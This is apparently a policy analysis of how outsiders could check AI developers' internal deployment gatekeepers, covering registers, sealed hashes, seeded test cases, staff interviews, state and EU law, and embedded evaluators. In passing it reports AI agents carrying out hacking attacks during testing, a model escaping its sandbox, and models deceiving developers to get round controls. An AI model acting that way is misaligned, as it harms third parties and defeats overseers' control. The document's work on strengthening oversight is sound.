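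The register would take little staff time, perhaps a few hours per model. But large developers train many variants, so it would need one entry per base model, with later versions listed beneath it. Comparing the register with the computing logs each year would take more work.

Somebody also has to check that the entries are true. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes an undercover inquiry by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress. GAO staff invented a medical ethics board with fictitious officials and a mailbox as its office, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) added the board to its public directory. Three HHS employees handled about 300 such registrations and 300 other applications a month, and did not check whether the contents were true. The GAO advertised the board as "HHS approved", and a real company sent it a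 study involving invasive surgery.

### What registration did for clinical trials

Medical researchers adopted trial registers to deal with a similar problem. A researcher who tests a useless drug on ten independent outcomes has a 40% chance of getting at least one statistically significant result at the usual 5% threshold. If nobody else knows which outcome the trial was meant to measure, the researcher can report whichever one was significant.

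*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Starting in 2000, researchers registered every trial and its main outcome in advance, which they had not done for any of the earlier trials.

| Result on the main outcome | 30 trials published before 2000 | 25 trials published from 2000 |
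|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 (40%) | 22 (88%) |
| Significant harm | 1 (3%) | 1 (4%) |

Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other measure of heart health. The researchers who ran those twelve might have claimed success if they had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards. An AI developer has the same freedom when it sees a model's results before deciding what the model had to pass.

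Kaplan and Irvin say their study cannot show that registration caused the drop from 57% to 8%. The two groups of trials also differ in date, so anything else that changed around 2000 could explain the drop. They rule out some alternatives, such as a change in how often trials compared the treatment with a placebo (about 60% did in both groups). But they accept that ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which makes a new treatment's benefit harder to detect.

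Studies in other fields found no such drop. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* reports that registered trials of cancer drugs were as likely to favour the drug as unregistered ones, and *Preregistration in practice* found no lower share of positive results among registered psychology studies. Researchers can also ignore what they registered. The *COMPare* project monitored five leading medical journals and found that trials often reported different outcomes from those specified in advance. The journals published 23 of the project's 58 correction letters, and two journals rejected every letter they received.

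For AI, this suggests that a register of developers' plans is useful mainly if someone compares it with what happened and can publish the differences. Otherwise, a developer has little reason to follow the plans it files.

### Sealed files and records of changes

A developer can use a cryptographic hash to prove that a document existed by a certain date without revealing its contents. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one comma in the file produces a different code, and nobody can work out the text from the code. Heron's developer could give a third party the hash of its release criteria on 2 March. In June it could show the criteria to an auditor, who would recalculate the hash and check that it matched the one from March.

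If OpenAI had lodged its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra before the final test results came in, it could now prove that it had not fitted them to the finished model. The same is true of whatever rule it applied to deception in GPT-6.1 Astra.

The third party should hold an encrypted copy of all the evidence behind a decision, including test results, staff warnings and dissents, because a hash is no use if the developer loses the file. Such a copy could help settle disputes about what a developer knew. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of obstructing its investigations. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* notes that no court has tested the state's claims. If a third party held an encrypted copy of the file from 7 July, the day OpenAI restarted its cyber tests, a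 judge could see what evidence the people who made that decision had.

Sealed files are especially useful for finding warnings that staff settled among themselves. If an auditor finds an alert in the monitoring logs but not in the gatekeeper's file, somebody decided not to pass it on.

A dishonest developer could seal ten contradictory sets of criteria and later open only the one that suited it. To prevent this, the third party should accept one numbered file for each entry in the register and keep every amendment with its date. It is harder to stop a company from leaving out awkward evidence, so an auditor also needs access to some of the original logs. The codes cost almost nothing to store. Full copies are more expensive because they must be guarded against theft, so they should exclude the model's weights and any working cyberattacks.

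A change record lists the differences between what a team submitted and what the gatekeeper approved, along with who asked for each change and how long it took. Heron's would include the ban on internet access. The American surveillance court's letters to the Senate relied on a count of such changes. A developer could inflate such a count by asking for more than it wanted. But if Heron's sealed plan from March mentions 500 business customers and the June request mentions 1,000, an auditor would have good reason to ask about the other 500.

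The same comparison would give outsiders some evidence of influence that does not appear in any minutes. If a team spends three weeks strengthening its safeguards before it asks for approval, its June request will differ from its March plan. The documents will not show whether the team feared the committee or its own customers, so someone would have to ask. Developers already log most changes to their software, so the main work would be separating the important changes from the trivial ones.

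### Why a company's own account is not enough

OpenAI might reply that it already explains its refusals, as Saachi Jain did for GPT-6.1 Astra. Drug companies also explain why the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not approve their drugs, and researchers have been able to compare those explanations with the FDA's own. The FDA lists its reasons in a "complete response letter" to the company. For years it kept most of these letters confidential unless it later approved the drug.

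Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA compared 61 of these letters, sent between August 2008 and June 2013, with the companies' press releases (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2015). Their study in the *BMJ* found that the press releases included only 93 of the letters' 687 statements, or 14%. Companies issued no press release for 11 of the letters. The FDA had asked for a new safety or efficacy trial in 32 letters, and 13 of the companies' announcements left that out. Seven letters reported higher death rates among treated patients, but only one press release mentioned this.

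A short press release can reasonably leave out some complaints about a factory or a label, but more deaths among treated patients is too important to omit. Jain gave two main reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, and outsiders cannot tell how many others, if any, were on OpenAI's full list.

Companies disclose even less about refusals that come earlier in the process. The FDA sometimes declines to review an application because it is too incomplete. Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*, found that applicants disclosed only 16 of 103 such refusals, and 5% of the reasons. OpenAI's committee does something similar when it asks for more data before a final review. Zico Kolter testified that these requests had often delayed a model, but OpenAI has not publicly attributed any of those delays to the committee.

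In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 of its complete response letters with the trade secrets removed, and said that companies "often misrepresent" its reasons. All the letters concerned drugs that the FDA had since approved, and most were already public (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*). The larger change came that September, when the FDA published 89 letters about applications that were still pending or that companies had withdrawn. The public had never had access to such letters before, according to *Radical Transparency, Act II* (Wicks and Butler, 2025). The agency also promised to release new letters promptly, but RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported one lawyer's warning that this might break the agency's own disclosure rules.

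An AI developer's committee could follow the FDA's example by recording its reasons when it makes each decision and publishing them itself, with secrets removed. The company's press office could still publish its own account, and readers could compare the two.

### Deciding old cases again

The checks so far would show what happened to a model and who knew about its faults, but not whether the gatekeeper decided sensibly. In a re-decision, an independent panel receives the file from a past decision as it stood that day, without the outcome or any later events, and says whether it would have approved the deployment.

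The panel must not know the outcome, because people who know an outcome tend to think it was obvious. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who were also told that one side had won rated that result as more likely than did those who read only the account. Anyone who knows about the Hugging Face attack will find the advice of 27 June hard to excuse.

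Panels also disagree. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees judge the same 166 papers separately. They disagreed on about a quarter of the papers, and each rejected more than half of what the other accepted. One panel's disagreement with a gatekeeper is therefore weak evidence. If a gatekeeper approved 20 models and two separate panels would both have refused the same four, the gatekeeper should have to explain those four approvals.

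Having a panel decide past cases again is most useful for approvals that the gatekeeper gave without a real examination. The panel can also review questions that somebody ruled outside the gatekeeper's remit, if it receives those entries from the register and says which ones the gatekeeper should have seen.

The method is weak because the panel relies on what the company wrote. If the file omits a bad test result, both the original committee and the panel may approve for the same poor reason. The method is also expensive. Five specialists who spend three days on each of 20 files need 300 working days, and a second panel doubles that. Randomly sampling five files a year would cut this to 75 days per panel, and staff would not know in advance which files the panel would read.

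### Seeded cases

A seeded case is a submission that a gatekeeper ought to refuse, made to test whether the gatekeeper does. Its builders know the right answer, which nobody can be sure of with a real model.

The GAO tried this on real ethics boards, which have to approve medical experiments on people. Its investigators invented a company, a surgical device and a doctor with a forged medical licence. They based the device on a real product that the FDA had withdrawn from the market, according to The Scientist's *Trial safety lacking, says GAO*, so they had good reason to expect a careful board to object. They then asked three commercial boards to approve a study of the device on patients.

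One board approved the study unanimously after minor edits and recorded in its minutes that the device was "probably very safe". The investigators had falsely claimed that the FDA had cleared the device for sale, and the board did not check the FDA's public database, which had no record of the clearance. The other two boards asked so many questions that the investigators gave up. One wanted the results of animal tests that the application mentioned, and a member of the other called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". Kutz reported that none of the three boards, including the two careful ones, questioned the doctor's forged papers.

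The GAO had picked boards with light initial paperwork, so its result of one failure in three does not estimate the failure rate for all boards. Even if only 10% of boards would have approved the study, a test of three boards would have caught at least one 27% of the time. After failing the test, Coast IRB stopped reviewing new studies of FDA-regulated products as a consequence, and soon announced that it would close (Koustas, 2009, *IRB Caught in GAO Sting is Closing its Doors*).

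A test of an AI gatekeeper could use the file of an old model that its developer had held back for good reason. An outside team would change the model's name and details and put the decisive test result in an appendix. No real launch would depend on the decision, so an approval would put nobody at risk.

How much would an outsider learn? After the ten approvals in the earlier example, the probability that the gatekeeper's power was real had fallen from 50% to 37%, or odds of about 0.60 to 1. Assume that a real gatekeeper refuses the seeded case 80% of the time and a nominal one 5% of the time. The new odds are

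after a refusal: 0.60 × (0.80 ÷ 0.05) = 9.6, a probability of about 91%

after an approval: 0.60 × (0.20 ÷ 0.95) = 0.13, a probability of about 11%

One seeded case would therefore move the outsider's opinion much further than the ten ordinary approvals did.

The developer's best defence is to find out which submission is the test. If the gatekeeper learns this half the time and always refuses when it does, a refusal raises the probability that the gatekeeper is real only from 37% to 51%. An approval still lowers it to 11%, because a gatekeeper that approves the file has evidently not recognised it as the test. The test also needs a clear flaw. If the flaw is so subtle that even a real gatekeeper would refuse only 30% of the time, an approval lowers the probability only to 31%.

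Testers could plant a warning instead of a whole submission. They might send on-call staff an alert like the one of 27 June and record whether it reaches the committee. This would test the part of the process that failed at OpenAI last summer, and the committee might never notice the test.

According to CenterWatch's *IRB Uncovers Congressional 'Sting' Operation*, Coast discovered the deception before the GAO announced it and denounced the application as fraud under federal and state law. A developer could remove that objection by agreeing in advance to a set number of tests a year without learning the dates. At least one person at the developer would probably have to know about each test, to stop staff from acting on a false alarm, and that person could leak it. Each test would also take weeks of specialist work and waste some of the gatekeeper's time. Reviewers might become more suspicious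 of genuine submissions, which would annoy the teams that send them but could improve the reviews.

### What staff can add

An engineer who decides not to raise a doubt usually writes nothing down, so an auditor has to ask engineers directly. Three questions would cover a lot: Have you seen anyone use a model before its approval? Have you changed or dropped a model because you expected the committee to refuse it? Have you kept a concern to yourself because you expected trouble from a manager? The last two would help the auditor tell engineers who respect the gatekeeper from those who fear their bosses, which can't be done from the committee's minutes.

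The auditor should choose the people to interview at random. If five of the 100 people who work on a model know about a skipped review, interviewing 20 of the 100 gives a 68% chance of including at least one of the five, and interviewing 40 gives a 93% chance. But if each of the five has only an even chance of mentioning the skipped review, 40 interviews are no more likely to reveal it than 20 interviews with candid staff. A developer could make the interviews even less revealing by choosing the interviewees itself or having a lawyer sit in. Two people could conduct 40 interviews in about a week.

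Protected reporting lets staff come forward without waiting for an auditor. Its value depends on whether they believe it is safe, and many people at AI developers have had reasons to doubt that. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that in 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a promise never to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws cover reports of illegal acts, but many of the dangers they feared were legal.

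OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers in autumn 2026 shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge such dismissals. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property. Another, Jasmine Wang, wrote that OpenAI had fired her for opening an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for her work and could not get the IT department to remove it. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), a research leader wrote in a memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns". OpenAI says it shared the memo with staff before the three posted on social media.

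Even if the researchers' account is right, they may have had no legal protection. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, who said Californian law protects people who report to the government or inside their company, but not those who go to private organisations or the press. He thought the protection probably shouldn't extend that far. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the state's newer AI law also covers fewer employees than its first drafts did.

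A developer could solve part of this by signing a contract that lets staff tell its auditor anything about a deployment decision and bars the developer from disciplining them for it. The company could still find another reason to punish someone, so the auditor would need to track what happens to staff after they speak. Managers would also have to tolerate some mistaken and malicious reports. Outsiders should not be much reassured if nobody reports anything, since staff may be silent because they are afraid.

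### Secrecy, security and candid advice

Developers will object that some of these records contain trade secrets, such as a list of unreleased models and their planned uses, which competitors could exploit. The public does not need to see that list. An auditor could read it under a duty of confidentiality, and the developer could publish totals six months later. The FDA releases its letters with commercial secrets removed.

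The security objection is stronger. A file that explains how a model broke out of its sandbox could help someone repeat the escape. The auditor should read such files on the developer's premises, and the third party should hold only their codes. The developer would then control the most sensitive evidence and could destroy a file, but the code would still prove that the file had existed.

Committees worry more about the objection over candour. Members who expect their remarks to be published may say less, or say only what will look good later. There is some evidence from America's Federal Reserve, whose interest-rate committee agreed in 1993 to publish transcripts of its meetings after five years. In a 2018 paper, the economists Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat compared meetings before and after the change. They found that members prepared more thoroughly afterwards but also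 conformed more, and their measure of influence suggested that the benefit was larger than the harm.

An AI safety committee can avoid most of the harm by publishing less than the Federal Reserve does. Outsiders need the decision, the reasons, the evidence the committee had and any formal dissent, but not a record of who changed their mind during the meeting. Some candor is still lost, because members may choose safer wording when later events could prove their written reasons wrong. But if the committee published no reasons, outsiders could not check its reasoning at all.

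### A minimum set of disclosures

Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to explain how it informed its committee about safety incidents, and to give specific numbers for the committee's funding and staff, so that outsiders can follow them from year to year. With the results of the checks above, a developer's annual disclosure could be quite short:

1. the text that defines the gatekeeper's remit, with the date of every change;
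2. the number of models that entered the register, and how each planned use closed, with internal and external uses counted separately;
3. the number of requests that changed after the gatekeeper's questions, and the length of each delay;
4. every use that began without a decision, and what the company did about it;
5. the gatekeeper's budget, staff and hours of work;
6. the results of seeded cases, re-decisions and staff interviews, in the words of the outsiders who conducted them.

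A hypothetical developer might report 24 planned uses in a year. Its committee approved 15, approved four with changes and refused one. Teams withdrew two requests after questions and abandoned one plan, and one use began without a decision. The usual count would give a refusal rate of 5%, or one in 20 decisions. But seven of the 24 planned uses, or 29%, were changed, withdrawn or refused after the committee reviewed them. The use that began without a decision may matter more than all the others, and it would not appear in a count of approvals and refusals.

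A developer could start publishing the first five items within a year, since they mostly require keeping and counting records, but the sixth depends on outsiders.

| Check | What it can expose | How a developer could defeat it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register | Models never submitted; requests withdrawn or left open | Keep models off it; describe uses vaguely | Low, plus an annual comparison with computing logs |
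| Sealed files | Criteria changed after the results; warnings the gatekeeper never saw | Leave out awkward evidence; seal several versions | Very low for codes; higher for full copies |
| Change records | Influence that stops short of refusal | Ask for more than it wants | Low |
| Re-decision | Careless approvals; questions wrongly ruled outside the remit | Write a one-sided file | High: 75 working days for five files |
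| Seeded cases | A nominal gatekeeper; warnings that stop with junior staff | Find out which case is the test | Weeks of specialist work per case |
| Staff interviews | Doubts that nobody raised or recorded | Choose or coach the interviewees | About a week for two interviewers |
| Protected reporting | Skipped reviews; pressure on staff | Punish people for some other stated reason | Time spent on mistaken reports |

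## Who could compel the checks

Nearly all of these checks need either the developer's consent or someone who can compel them. Four questions help to compare the officials, courts and evaluators who might do so. Can they see the models a gatekeeper refused, and the decisions nobody referred to it? Can they order the developer to stop? How can they penalise a developer that ignores them? Who appoints and pays them?

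### What California can ask of OpenAI

OpenAI signed a memorandum with California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, in October 2025 as a condition of its restructuring. The memorandum gives him rights over OpenAI that he does not have over its rivals.

Senior executives must be available to Bonta's office every quarter, or more often if needed, and members of the nonprofit's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available twice a year (paragraph 18). OpenAI must also supply timely information about its operations. The availability requirement does not cover the Safety and Security Committee, which holds the refusal power. But OpenAI must send Bonta the contract that defines the committee's approval right (paragraph 9), so he can presumably find out whether a launch must wait if the committee says nothing.

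The public gets less. OpenAI must publish a report on progress towards its mission at least once a year (paragraph 17). Not For Private Gain expected the first report around the end of October 2026 and asked OpenAI to disclose in it when and how the committee had halted or delayed models. The memorandum doesn't require that disclosure, so a report on grants and medical discoveries could satisfy paragraph 17 without mentioning any refusals.

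The memorandum gives Bonta no power to stop a release. OpenAI's nonprofit must give him 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission, a cut in its special voting rights or a headquarters move out of California (paragraph 19). He can hire experts to review such a change at the nonprofit's expense (paragraph 20), but this power does not cover the release of a model, even one at the Critical level.

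The memorandum sets no fine either. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco (paragraph 24), which could order OpenAI to do what it promised. Such an order would help if the company weakened the committee without telling Bonta, but much less if the committee approved a dangerous launch, because the approval would break none of the terms.

California Attorney General Bonta's November 2026 lawsuit could achieve more. It relies on the state's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, which apply to any business. The complaint focuses on the research stage, where OpenAI's gatekeepers have the smallest role. It alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards while training and experimenting with models, after assuring the public that it strictly controlled this work. The Associated Press reports that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices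 and give up the profits from them.

A judge could therefore order the kind of stop that Bonta cannot order himself. The state's lawyers can also ask the court to make OpenAI hand over internal records. Bonta blames the July attack on a company culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). To prove that, the state will need the records to show who made which decisions and what they knew.

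The size of any penalty depends on how the court counts violations. California's unfair-competition law allows up to $2,500 for each one. If each of the 80 or so alleged losses of control counted as one violation, the maximum would be about $200,000. If OpenAI had misled a million users and each user counted as one violation, the maximum would be $2.5 billion.

Lawsuits are slow, and OpenAI will probably have replaced the models at issue several times before this one ends. But a victory for the state would affect other developers too. No law required OpenAI to describe its testing as strictly controlled. If a court finds that description deceptive, voluntary safety promises will carry some legal risk, and cautious lawyers may advise companies to make fewer.

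### State laws on frontier models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Developers must send these every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The agency can learn from the summaries how a developer judged the risks, but not who asked for approval or whether anyone refused it. The public cannot obtain the summaries through a records request.

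Developers also have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Most of the definition requires actual harm, but it also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute whether the July attack qualifies. It injured nobody, and the agents were being tested, but OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception.

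The whistleblower rules may be more useful to a gatekeeper. Large developers must give staff who work on these risks an anonymous way to report them, and must tell officers and directors at least once a quarter what staff have reported. A warning can then reach the board without going through a manager who dismissed it. But a quarterly report would have been too slow for the warning of 27 June 2026, because OpenAI restarted its cyber tests ten days later.

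Under SB 53, covered employees can sue a developer that retaliates against them for reporting a danger. Only the Attorney General can seek the law's fines of up to $1 million per violation, and the law gives nobody the power to block a model. A fine that small would not change the developer's choice in the earlier example of a six-week delay.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules and charge developers fees. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident and will face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

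The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stronger. It made refusal a legal duty by prohibiting a developer from deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul and the legislators then agreed to remove the prohibition and replace much of the text with wording modelled on California's law. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed SB 1047, a bill that contained a comparable prohibition and required annual outside audits.

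California legislators have also tried to regulate the people who would do the checking. AB 1405, introduced in 2025, proposed that AI auditors register with the state and follow rules on conflicts of interest. SB 813, from the same session, proposed that the Attorney General designate private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, and certified developers would have received some protection from lawsuits. That protection is risky because it gives a company less reason to listen to its own safety staff.

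### The European power to withdraw a model

The European Commission already has powers that the American states lack. Its AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask for the source code. Under Article 93, it can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine developers that do not comply with the rules or these requests up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

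This power covers models on the European market, so a developer could withdraw a model there and keep selling it elsewhere. The Act also exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, so the test that led to the Hugging Face attack would probably have fallen outside it.

The AI Office has a partial view of refusals. Developers that follow the Code of Practice send it a report before they put a model on the market, explaining why the risks are acceptable. If a gatekeeper refuses the model, the developer never has to write that report. But under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model's training passing 10²⁵ computing operations, or of learning that it will. An official who compared the notifications with the reports could notice models that had a notification but no report. This would give the office a rough version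 of the register, but it would leave out the planned uses and any model the developer never meant to sell in Europe.

Developers do not pay or appoint the Commission's staff, but they supply much of the evidence the staff rely on, unless the AI Office uses its power to run its own evaluation.

### Evaluators whom the developers invite

In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors that work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. The two companies have kept the promise to different degrees.

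Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or Anthropic's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR may dispute these in public without revealing the withheld information.

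On these terms, METR could probably discover that Anthropic had refused an internal deployment if someone had recorded the refusal. However, the terms exclude customer data, model architecture and legally privileged information. The last exclusion could hide part of a decision, because the company might treat a lawyer's advice on whether a launch needed a review as privileged. Mira Murati's testimony about OpenAI concerned a claim that lawyers had given such advice, clearing a model to bypass the safety board.

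Anthropic gives other evaluators less access than METR, which has the highest of three planned tiers. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest, where evaluators investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that OpenAI's November agreements with four organisations are more restrictive than the "employee level" access Sam Altman had promised. Apollo Research may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its assessors, they must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. In the copy of the story on Head Topics, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

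The approval rule makes non-decisions much harder to find. An engineer who watched colleagues use a model without permission would have to let OpenAI know that she wanted to discuss it. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

The work also varies in length and subject. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site studying how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. ITPro reports that Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish its findings. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of the investigation, including, in many cases, who joins the assessors'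 teams. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's voluntary decision to admit them, but concludes that the pilot does not fulfil Altman's pledge.

METR's published reviews of Anthropic give some idea of what this kind of access can produce. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from the models it had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR had read the confidential version of the evidence and publicly questioned how the company applied its own criterion, which outside bodies almost never do in this industry.

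The review appeared on 5 November, nearly four months after the date it assessed, which was too late to affect how Anthropic used the models in the summer. METR also had no power to make the company act on the disagreement.

Readers also cannot check METR's reasoning. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check. He argued that explaining what sped up the company's research would show others how to go faster too, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a fair reason to withhold technical details but a poor one for hiding who approved a deployment, since rivals learn nothing about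 building models from a committee's vote.

Grading audits could let a customer or a legislator tell a six-week pilot from years of close access without reading either contract. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", ranging from a time-limited audit to continuous verification that is meant to hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor.

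The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, also calls for outside auditors. OpenAI cites it as a reason for its four agreements, and Anthropic mentions it alongside its own pledge. The Accord is voluntary, so a company that appointed a weak auditor, or none, would face no penalty under it. As with the embedded evaluators, each company chooses who examines it, which gives an assessor who hopes to be invited back some reason to soften its criticism.

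| Outside body | Can it see refused or unmade decisions? | Can it order a stop? | Penalty | Who appoints and pays it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney General, under OpenAI's memorandum | It can ask at regular meetings | No | No fine; a court can enforce the terms | California's voters and taxpayers; the nonprofit pays for some experts |
| Attorney General, through the lawsuit | Yes, if the court orders disclosure | A judge can | Civil penalties and loss of profits | California's voters and taxpayers |
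| California, under SB 53 | Only summaries of internal risk assessments | No | Up to $1 million per violation | The state |
| New York, under the RAISE Act (from 2027) | Only through developers' filings | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | The state, partly from developers' fees |
| European Commission | In part, by comparing notifications with reports | Yes, for the European market | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | The EU |
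| METR at Anthropic | Probably, if somebody recorded them | No | Publication | Anthropic chooses it |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Only within the agreed subjects | No | Publication, with redactions | OpenAI chooses them |
| Auditors under the White House Accord | Depends on each contract | No | None | Each company chooses its own |

Public bodies can impose penalties but see little of how a gatekeeper decides, while the evaluators with the best view can only publish.

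### Amodei's five principles

In his essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei outlined a federal law that would combine the two. He wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, since a single company that defected could put the public at risk. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarise its five principles:

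1. Developers would assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it, before using it internally and before releasing it. They would also disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, internal use or further training if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
3. Every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators.
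4. Developers would wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait.
5. Safety and security standards would rise with a model's capability. An agency could block any model that passed a threshold without meeting them.

To block a model under principle 2, officials must find that it poses an unacceptable risk. Under principle 5, they need only find that it has reached a given capability and lacks the required safeguards, even if nobody expects imminent harm. That finding is easier to make quickly, and a developer could predict it.

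The first principle would do the most to expose non-decisions, in which a team starts using a model without asking anyone. At present, that may break only a company rule. If the law required a risk assessment before internal use, not having one would itself be a violation, and an evaluator with employee-like access could check for the document.

Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed. He would also keep existing liability, so a company that obeyed the rules could still be liable for carelessness. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both positions but doubts that the assessments and audits would constrain developers much. He expects that developers could game any required report, and points to Anthropic's separate framework for SB 53.

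Others consider the plan far too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have introduced a bill that would permanently ban "superintelligent" AI and pause advanced development until federal rules exist. Common Dreams reports that Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project expect case-by-case approval to fail, because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. They think companies would continue as before, but with official approval. Measuring danger is difficult, but a permanent ban has a similar problem, since somebody has to decide which systems count as superintelligent. A general pause would avoid that problem but would also stop safe work.

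Charlie Bullock of LawAI likes much of the essay but distrusts Anthropic, which he says has supported exactly one federal bill, an industry draft from October. According to Common Dreams, that draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when it posed an imminent catastrophic harm. That blocking power is much narrower than principle 5. Amodei says he will make passing his principles one of his top priorities, so outsiders can easily compare Anthropic's position on the next bill with the essay.

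Critics on the other side oppose such a law. HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) calls the plan a way to restrict American rivals while leaving Chinese developers unrestricted, and reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scores only 0.6 points below GPT-6 Astra on one index. It also argues that the likely auditors share funders and personal ties with Anthropic, and quotes a complaint that Anthropic's sample legislation would cover models trained with 10²⁵ operations, about a hundredth of what the leading models now use.

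Legislators could fix the threshold by changing one number. The point about China is harder to answer, because a rule that holds back only American models does little good if equally dangerous ones are available from other countries. Amodei proposes to keep the American lead through stronger controls on chip exports, remote use of data centres and distillation. Whether that works depends on how large the lead is, and one index is weak evidence of its size.

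Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation they pass. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

### Whether an outside veto would weaken the internal one

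If Congress gave an agency the power to block models, a developer's own committee might become less careful, assuming the agency would catch whatever the committee missed. Executives might even prefer to leave refusals to the agency, because a refusal by the state annoys customers and investors less than a refusal by the company.

If an internal gatekeeper stops 60 of 100 unsafe models, 40 get through. An outside agency that independently catches half of the models that reach it would reduce that to 20. But if the gatekeeper relaxes and stops only 20, then 80 reach the agency, which stops 40 and lets 40 through, so the public is no safer than it was without the agency. In this example, the agency's veto helps as long as the gatekeeper still stops more than 20.

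The agency would also have to catch faults that the company misses. If it reads the same file and also fails to notice that a hazard is missing from it, a second approval adds nothing. The US Federal Aviation Administration had to certify Boeing's 737 MAX, but it had delegated much of the work to Boeing's own employees. Its officials did not fully understand a new flight-control system that could push the aircraft's nose down. Two 737 MAX crashes, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killed 346 people.

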